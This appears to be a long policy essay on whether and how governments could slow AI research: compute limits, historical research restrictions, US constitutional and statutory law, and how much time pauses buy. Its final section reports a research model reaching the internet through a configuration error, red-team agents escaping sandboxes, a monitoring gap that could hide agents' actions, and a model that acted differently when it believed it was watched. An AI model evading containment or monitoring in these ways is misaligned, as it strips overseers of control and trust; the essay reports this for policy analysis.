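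Whether this leads to an explosion depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise this in a number, r, the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each improvement increases the workforce by more than enough to offset the harder problems that remain, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

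A shortage of compute for experiments could get in the way. In the Cobb-Douglas case, only the labour part of research effort grows on fixed hardware, so Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion becomes:

r × (1−γ) > 1

If γ is 0.5, an explosion requires r to be above 2, which is higher than any central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. With r at 1.9, γ would have to be below 0.47, and with r at 1.2, below 0.17. This assumes that the estimates of r describe labour and compute together, which is uncertain. If compute and labour are complements, the condition is even harder to meet, because ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

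Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they argue that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that AI systems might get better at this. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same information, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. This would be a large but one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to get more information from the same computing power. Chan and colleagues also think that AI systems might improve one model repeatedly through post-training instead of waiting for long training runs, though nobody knows how far that can go.

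Newer theoretical work hasn't resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but deliberately leaves compute for experiments out of its model.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI research is already close to accelerating by itself. They estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, corresponds to algorithms about 15% more efficient. They assume that r is about 1, so research effort has to grow by about 15% to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if a model one point better made research at least 15% more productive.

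The researchers estimate that each extra point in a model's score actually raises engineers' productivity by at most about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, which the researchers treat as an upper limit because they think the staff's estimate is too high. They also think that the effect of each point is growing.

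The comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. The assumption that r is 1 comes from a study in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year. With Epoch AI's best guess of ten times a year instead, and everything else unchanged, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If AI makes researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the estimate falls to about 4%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

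In another METR test, AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training beyond the existing record. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little more progress after spending a few thousand dollars on each attempt. Returns from human contributors' work declined much more slowly. This suggests that running more copies of today's agents is a poor substitute for human researchers, even when computing power isn't the main constraint, though better models may not have the same weakness.

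### Why automation could make hardware limits more effective

Human researchers need chips only for experiments, but AI researchers also need them to think. If a government cut a company's compute to a fifth of its current level, the company could run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers to plan them.

In the Cobb-Douglas example, which is only a rough guide, a fivefold cut in compute makes progress 2.2 times slower with human researchers and γ at 0.5. With AI researchers, the cut also reduces labour to a fifth. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, this loss of labour might slow progress by another factor of 1.5, making it about 3.3 times slower overall. If compute and labour are complements and AI makes labour abundant, experiments become the only constraint, and a fivefold cut could make progress nearly five times slower.

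Companies have started to use AI agents for more of their research work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. As agents running on chips do more of the research work, officials could control more of it by controlling chips.

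However, a stronger effect from cutting compute does not make a freeze safe. Companies would keep their existing chips, which might be enough to run millions of AI researchers. If the conditions for a software explosion hold, progress would still accelerate, and having fewer chips would only delay and slow the acceleration. A government that wanted to restrain automated research by restricting hardware would therefore probably have to reduce the compute available for it rather than just stop that compute from growing. Rules on companies' compute shares would do this.

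### Chinese laboratories under export controls

The Chinese AI industry is the closest thing to a real test, because its access to advanced chips has been restricted since 2022. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a weaker version of the H100. Meta used 30.8 million hours on H100s for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that export controls can't completely prevent progress. Barnett goes further and argues that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for it. Five of the 17 inventions he traced in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, although he notes that companies tend to cite their own work.

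The case shows that researchers with fewer and weaker chips can make important improvements. We can't know how many more they would have made with better access, because nobody can observe the same companies without the controls. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The chip-time figures also cover only training, not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that Chinese companies, like OpenAI, use most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs. A shortage could therefore have slowed DeepSeek's research without affecting these figures.

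The controls also had large gaps, and Chinese companies could distil American models and read papers by American researchers who had plenty of compute. Under a worldwide limit on hardware, nobody would have that much compute, so there would be fewer new methods to copy. China's experience is therefore a better guide to the effects of one country restricting another than to those of an international freeze.

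### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct way to measure how much research depends on compute is to vary labour and compute separately. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and compare how much each team improves the algorithms. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper, and it would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

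Companies would learn little from small changes, however. With γ at 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies output by 1.47 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.33 if σ is 0.5. Noise could easily hide that difference in a few research projects. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 4.6 and 1.8 respectively. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people, but companies could easily give it ten times as many AI agents, as long as they counted the agents' chips separately from those used for experiments.

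The companies would also have to test the resulting methods in models much larger than the ones the teams had worked with. Otherwise a team with little compute might appear to do well by finding improvements that only help small models. Repeating the trial with two different sizes of final model would show whether the compute needed for experiments grows with the largest training runs, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two versions mainly differ. Only the leading companies have enough chips to do this properly. In the meantime, they could publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for this, and it would take little effort.

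## What law and precedent say about restricting research

If limits on hardware only partly slow the search for better algorithms, a government that wants to slow it further has to restrict the research itself. Americans have tried restricting research on nuclear weapons, cryptography, genetic engineering and dangerous viruses, with very different results.

| Field | What people restricted | Who enforced it | How long it held | What it delayed |
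|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Publication of weapons research and access to it | Physicists from 1940, then the federal government | In law since 1946; six months against one magazine | Probably some countries' bombs, by an unknown amount |
| Cryptography | Papers, patents and exported software | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the export authorities | From the 1970s to 2000, with many gaps | Strong encryption in exported products, but hardly any research |
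| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms | Biologists, then the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as funder | Seven months for the moratorium, a few years for strict rules | Some gene cloning, by months or a few years |
| Gain-of-function research | Federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | The federal government as funder | Three years, and again from May 2025 | 21 projects, of which 10 later got exemptions |

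### Nuclear secrets

Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before the American government did. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their work on chain reactions, but a group in Paris published anyway. By 1940 more physicists had agreed to withhold their results. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by Mark and Scher (2025), quotes a history of classification on one of these results, a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the result may have set the German programme back, though Germany also spent far less on its programme than the United States did.

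Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project, still tested a bomb in 1949. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, probably more because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make than because of secrecy.

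In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* was about to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government went to court, and Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

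### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced research on codes. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. British government mathematicians had discovered it several years earlier and kept it secret, which delayed everyone else by only those few years.

American officials tried several ways to regain control of cryptography research. In 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might break export law by presenting their work. The next year, the government put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then withdrew it after protests. In the 1980s, researchers could voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for review, and the agency rarely asked for changes.

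The 1990s fight over encryption was mostly about products. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. In 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to break a message protected by one of the weaker versions. PGP, a strong American encryption program, had by then spread worldwide over the internet. Prosecutors investigated its author for three years but brought no charges. As online commerce grew, software companies pressed for change, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. By then, the restrictions had weakened the security of many ordinary users without stopping encryption research.

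### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from cancer viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The NIH made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

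It helped that the moratorium was short, covered a few identifiable experiments and had a planned end. The field was also small, and most researchers depended on public money. Companies did not have to follow the NIH rules, though many did. By 1978, however, several groups were racing to produce human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain to satisfy the rules on human genes. The start-up Genentech avoided those rules by building the genes from chemicals, and it finished first.

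Biologists relaxed the rules as experience suggested the experiments were safer than they had feared. AI researchers may not get the same reassurance, because a method that proves harmless in a small model can still contribute to a dangerous large one.

### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn what makes them more contagious or deadly. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in either way. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects but later let 10 of them continue, partly because researchers needed some of the work to develop treatments. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals.

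In May 2025, an executive order again paused funding for dangerous experiments and called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government missed the deadline. The order also directed officials to propose ways to control research that receives no federal funding, because withholding grants doesn't stop a laboratory that doesn't need them. Throughout, officials have had to predict what an experiment would produce before deciding whether the restriction applied. Officials under MIRI's draft treaty would similarly have to predict whether a new training method would advance general-purpose AI.

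### What made restrictions hold

Five conditions help to explain the different results, and AI research has few of them:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Few experts | At first | At first | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| State funding | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
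| Agreement on the danger | Yes | No | Provisionally | No | No |
| Weak commercial demand | Yes | No | At first | Yes | No |

The scarce material in AI research is advanced chips, and they are scarce only for researchers who need to run large experiments. Few people are critical to the leading companies' research, but many more could learn to do similar work. Private investors pay for most of this research, so the government cannot stop it by withholding grants, as the NIH could with the research it funded.

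There is no agreement on the danger either. When the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Commercial demand may be the largest difference between AI developers' situation and the biologists'. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with today's AI race and argues that commercial rivals, unlike scientific ones, rarely hold back.

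AI therefore looks most like cryptography, where voluntary review had little effect and commercial pressure eventually defeated the export rules. But strong encryption runs on any home computer, while testing a method in a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a restriction on large experiments is more likely to last than one on ideas.

### Successes that nobody sees

One objection to this comparison is that people hear about restrictions when they fail. If a scientist abandons a dangerous project or keeps a discovery secret, historians may find no record of it.

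In cryptography, a field that people usually cite as a failure of secrecy, one important technique stayed secret for about sixteen years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a standard encryption method knew of a powerful way to attack such codes, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, did not disclose it. Academics published the technique only around 1990, and one of the IBM designers revealed the earlier discovery in 1994.

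So a small group with no close competitors can sometimes delay an idea for a long time. But failed restrictions can also stay hidden. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous programme to make them. Western governments had suspicions, but learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Known cases may therefore make restrictions look less or more effective than they were. The objection is a reason not to treat the cryptography precedent as decisive, but it doesn't prove that AI research would be easier to restrict.

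### Publishing and experimenting under US law

American law treats a limit on publishing very differently from a limit on using chips. Courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance, called a "prior restraint", violates the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that courts could block publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people, and courts have often used his wording since.

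Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test. He could also rely on a federal law that specifically allowed such orders, whereas the government had no such law in the Pentagon Papers case. But his decision doesn't bind other courts, because the case ended before an appeals court could rule.

Mark and Scher conclude that the government would have to pass the same test if it classified private AI research and enforced the secrecy in court. They wrote in 2025 that nothing had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way the bomb had demonstrated that of nuclear physics. The Hugging Face attack has since provided some evidence, but it would hardly help the government suppress a paper on a better training method, because the paper would lead to harm only if somebody else used the method, at great expense, to build a dangerous model. The government could much more easily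 justify suppressing instructions for making a biological weapon.

This is a serious difficulty for MIRI's treaty, in which Scher and colleagues would have governments stop people from publishing or teaching banned methods. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, as the Supreme Court made clear in 1957. Congress could instead punish people after they publish, but by then others would know the method, and a trial might reveal more secrets. A publication ban would also do little to slow research at the leading companies, which already keep many of their best methods secret. It would mainly affect universities and developers of open models.

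The government has more freedom to restrict experiments than speech. It already limits who may handle dangerous pathogens, and no court has recognised a general right to experiment. Limits on training runs would resemble the pathogen rules, but a ban that covered seminars or calculations on paper would look much more like a ban on speech.

Limits on compute raise even fewer problems because, in Mark and Scher's view, the First Amendment does not cover hardware. A company might reply that taking away its chips is like taking away a newspaper's press, and the Supreme Court did strike down a special tax on paper and ink in 1983. A limit that applies regardless of what a model writes about would be easier to defend, since it would give officials no power to favour one opinion over another. Local governments can also restrict new data centres through planning rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman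 Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 restrictive measures passed in local votes in November 2026, mostly because of worries about electricity bills, noise and infrastructure.

If courts decided that the First Amendment protects AI models, the government could still require licences. It would have to set clear standards, decide quickly, justify every refusal and allow appeals to the courts. It would also need less proof of danger to require licences than to ban publication. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring evidence that the groups were about to attack the United States.

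AI Futures Project's plan could raise a different speech problem because it would require companies to publish much of their safety research, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Companies could argue that they have a right to keep their results private. The government would have a stronger case if it required only factual reports to a regulator.

### Computer code as speech

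The claim that Americans have a constitutional right to write and share AI software usually rests on two cases about cryptography. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

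The Ninth Circuit later withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, which people who cite it often leave out. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code and stressed that not all software counts as expression.

The other plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. He lost in the district court but persuaded the Sixth Circuit in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, according to *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That precedent still stands, but it is narrower than it sounds. The Sixth Circuit returned the case to the lower court without striking down the export rules, and held that judges should also consider what a program can do when they weigh the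 government's reasons for regulating it.

Later courts have usually sided with the government on that point. One upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Mark and Scher list other courts that allowed restrictions on nuclear reactor software and trading programs, although the judges disagreed about whether the programs were speech.

Courts would probably protect the algorithms used for training as speech, because people write and discuss them, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. If so, a government could restrict a finished model more easily than the ideas behind it. That would help it slow the spread of dangerous models, but not the search for better methods.

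### Patents and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the US government its clearest existing power over private discoveries. If a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patent office can order an applicant to keep the invention secret for a year, and can renew the order. Anyone who publishes anyway loses the right to a patent and may go to prison. Several thousand orders are in force. But the law would rarely help with AI, because orders usually follow a patent application, and most companies protect their training methods as trade secrets instead. An order also doesn't stop the inventor from continuing the research.

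Export law restricts the transfer of technology to foreigners, including foreign employees of American companies in the United States. An engineer who explains a controlled technique to a Chinese colleague in California may need a licence. But the main export regulations don't cover most published information or the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish. A policy President Reagan adopted in 1985 says the government should classify such research when it needs to keep it secret.

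Because of the exclusion, a technique that may need a licence while it is secret usually doesn't need one once it is published. The now-abandoned federal control on advanced models' weights had a similar exception for weights that were already public. So export rules can keep an American company's unpublished methods from a foreign competitor, but they don't slow research inside the company, and they might give it a reason to publish.

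### Could existing laws impose a slowdown?

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a robust system for licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new law. They thought some existing powers could do part of the job, including export controls, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

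The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The government used this allocation power during the war to ration metals such as copper and aluminium, but presidents have barely used it since.

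On a broad reading of the Act, the president could order AI companies to reserve most of their compute for customers or safety research, which is roughly what AI Futures Project proposes. A reader commenting on the proposals objected that using the Act to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose, because Congress wrote it to increase production. That overstates the difference, since rationing copper also stopped some factories from making what they wanted. But the Act limits control over civilian markets to scarce materials that are essential for defence, and the government would have to explain how a slowdown promotes defence. A court might uphold a reallocation of chips but would probably reject a general ban on improving models. AEI finds no clear provision in the Act for stopping AI.

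Even a modest use of the Act has been contentious. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report on their models, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, called this a significant overreach of the president's authority.

Another part of the Defense Production Act might be more useful, because it lets the government organise voluntary agreements among companies that competition law might otherwise forbid. Trump used it for munitions makers in June 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Amodei wants AI companies to agree to limit the rate of progress, and this kind of agreement could protect them from antitrust lawsuits. But the president would have to see a slowdown as good for national defence, and no company would have to take part. The Act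 was due to expire in September 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* shows the administration still relying on it in October.

IEEPA gives the president economic powers in a national emergency. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that it does not authorise tariffs. The commenter takes this as a sign that courts would also reject its use to slow AI. But the decision rests largely on the difference between regulating and taxing. IEEPA lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, and a limit on compute is closer to a prohibition than to a tax. The justices also declined to define the full extent of the president's power to regulate imports.

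The broader reasoning that worries the commenter also lacked a majority in that case. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which a president who claims extraordinary power needs clear authorisation from Congress, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more reached the same result by ordinary interpretation of the law. But earlier majorities have applied the doctrine, and a president who claimed control over the AI industry under a vague statute would probably face it.

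A more basic problem is that IEEPA is much better suited to cutting off a foreign laboratory than to slowing an American one. It requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it covers property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas would be hard to reach under those terms, even if foreigners own some of its shares. The Act also excludes most publications and other informational materials.

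Presidents can sometimes get results before a court rules. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the threat might work even if the legal argument was weak, because it only had to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Similar threats could slow a company down for a while, but they would depend on the president's wishes and could fail as soon as the company went to court. They are therefore a poor basis for a slowdown meant to last years.

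### A new act of Congress

Congress could remove most of the doubt about authority, but not the First Amendment's limits. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" might make the power hard to use for a slowdown meant to start well before a disaster.

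The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause on training, modifying or fine-tuning systems that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The pause would last until a new federal department had enough staff and had written its safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The department's head would adjust the threshold each year, which might partly offset improvements in algorithms. However, research on smaller models could continue during the pause.

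In September, the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. They would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and many may not support it. Trump could also veto it, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

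The commenter on AI Futures Project's proposals estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including one or two for an agency to write the regulations. Another reader replied that Congress has passed laws within days in an emergency. Congress did pass the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and a law could set a compute limit itself, without waiting for an agency. But auditors would still need training and access to the companies, and a law drafted in a panic might restrict far more research than necessary.

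### China and the European Union

The Chinese government would face much weaker legal obstacles. China's constitution guarantees freedom of scientific research, but courts can't strike down laws that violate it. Since late 2023, national rules have required an extra expert review for some sensitive research, including work on certain highly autonomous decision systems. The government has chosen not to go much further, and its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research on systems that developers don't offer to the public. Whether China restricts AI research therefore depends mainly on what its leaders want.

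The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research as well as speech, but allows proportionate limits in the public interest. A European law against a narrow class of dangerous experiments might be valid, and would be easier to justify than a vague ban on improving algorithms. The AI Act doesn't currently provide the power to impose either ban, because it exempts models developed solely for scientific research and most research done before a product reaches the market.

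European export rules also exclude basic research and public information, but the meaning of "basic" is open to dispute. In 2012, the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send an American journal his paper on a more contagious form of bird flu. He applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

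## How much time a slowdown could buy, and whether it could be used

A government may find a lawful way to delay its own companies substantially and still gain the world very little time, because companies elsewhere would carry on.

### Delay at home and delay in the world

Suppose the leading country is 24 months away from a dangerous capability and a rival country is 6 months behind it. At full speed, the leader gets there in month 24 and the rival in month 30. If the leader halves its speed, it needs 48 months, but the rival still arrives in month 30, so the world gains only 6 months.

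The rival might slow down too, because it would have less to copy. At three-quarters of its former speed, it would need 40 months to do 30 months of work, and the world would gain 16 months.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | World gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Month 24 | Month 30 | Nothing |
| Half | Full | Month 48 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | Month 48 | Month 40 | 16 months |
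| Half | Half | Month 48 | Month 60 | 24 months |

The general formula is

time gained = min(T/s, (T + L)/r) − T

where T is the time the leader would need at full speed, L is its lead, and s and r are the leader's and the rival's speeds as fractions of full speed.

Beyond a certain point, slowing the leader further adds no time, because the rival arrives first. Against a rival at full speed, that point is 80% of the leader's former speed, at which both arrive in month 30. Against a rival at three-quarters speed, it is 60%. A leader at half speed has therefore slowed too much in both cases, unless it speeds up again when the rival gets close. A rival at full speed would draw level in month 12. If the leader then returned to full speed, both would arrive in month 30.

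Nobody has measured how much a rival slows when it has less to copy. AI Futures Project has estimated how far behind Chinese developers are and how long they would need to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Together, these estimates imply that a full stop would cut Chinese speed roughly in half. If American companies only slowed down, they would still produce things worth copying, so a reasonable guess is that Chinese developers would keep three-quarters of their speed.

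The example also assumes that research speeds stay constant, which would not hold if research were automated. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that if OpenAI stops for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. A competitor whose AI systems did all its research might do several months of work in that time. For the same reason, a lead shrinks in calendar time as research accelerates. If automation tripled everyone's speed, the rival would do six months of today's work in two, so the leader could stop for only two months before the rival caught up.

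### How long the lead is

One of the newest estimates comes from Amodei's November essay. As Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports, he thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Others have measured somewhat different things:

| Source | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | How far behind Chinese developers are now | 4–8 months |
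| AI Futures Project | Time they would need to catch up if American companies stopped | About a year |
| ChinaTalk | How far behind Chinese developers are now | 6–7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The gap if they couldn't follow American companies so closely | 13–14 months |
| Amodei | The most by which American companies usually lead | 6–12 months |
| Institute for Progress | Time until Chinese organisations match Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws (a forecast) | About 8 months |

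Estimates of the current American lead agree fairly well, at about half a year. But outsiders mostly have to compare released models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself looks less far ahead than it is. Anthropic has now paused the general release of new frontier models, which will make the American lead harder to measure.

The longer figures are more useful for a slowdown by the United States alone, since Chinese developers would lose some of the help they now get. But they are more speculative, because Chinese companies have always had American ones to follow. All the figures assume that nobody steals an American model. Scher and colleagues expect an American halt to gain much less time than a joint halt with China.

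If the danger is that anyone could misuse a capability, the date that matters is when someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. That could be the day a Chinese company catches up, if the company publishes its best model, or much later.

The gaps between companies within the United States are even smaller, so a company that pauses alone can give the world at most a few extra months, and only if it was in the lead.

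### What the pauses of 2026 gained

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good answers.) The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Rodriguez says the hold lasted a few weeks.

Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause so that staff could check how models behaved and whether new safeguards worked. OpenAI cut its research environments off from the internet more thoroughly and monitored its most capable models more closely. The Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports the company's estimate that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. With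 a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work. Within three months, the monitoring would displace as much of that work as a two-week stop, so it may slow OpenAI more than the pause did.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced this on 23 October.

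In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released a fix, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

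Outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified this.

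OpenAI stopped using its best models internally during the September pause, so the pause was also a brief trial of keeping new models out of research. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. The pause may therefore have slowed research more than a halt to training alone would have, depending on how well staff could manage with older models.

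Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident led to the delay, and that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The world gains very little time from the delay because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland's group estimates the gain at two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's competitors have not waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

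Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research has disappointed people who want a real slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström supposes that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by at most 12 weeks, and researchers could shorten the delay by continuing to work with the previous model.

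These pauses barely delayed dangerous capabilities anywhere, but OpenAI did use the time. A company can find and close escape routes in days or weeks, especially if AI agents do much of the searching. Judging whether a model has safe aims takes much longer. When evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about half the time it recognized that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the evaluators reported that they could not judge the model's safety, but OpenAI released it anyway.

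### Catching up after a pause

Another objection is that AI could improve much faster after a longer pause than it would have without one. If chipmakers keep making better chips while AI companies are forbidden to train better models, the companies will have far more computing power when the pause ends. This unused capacity is called a hardware overhang.

Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away, and governments pause progress for 12 months. If progress then resumes at its old speed, the capability arrives in month 36. If developers catch up halfway, it arrives in month 30. If they catch up completely, it arrives in month 24, and the world has gained no time. The world may even be worse off, because two years of progress would happen in one, and safety researchers would have less time with each new model.

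Better algorithms could add to the jump. Suppose that during a two-year ban on training, algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. When the ban ended, a company could get about 15 times as much effective compute for the same money, with a factor of 9 coming from algorithms and 1.7 from hardware. The real jump would probably be smaller, since researchers couldn't test their methods on large models during the ban. Still, a government that freezes training but not research should worry more about the algorithms that accumulate than about the chips.

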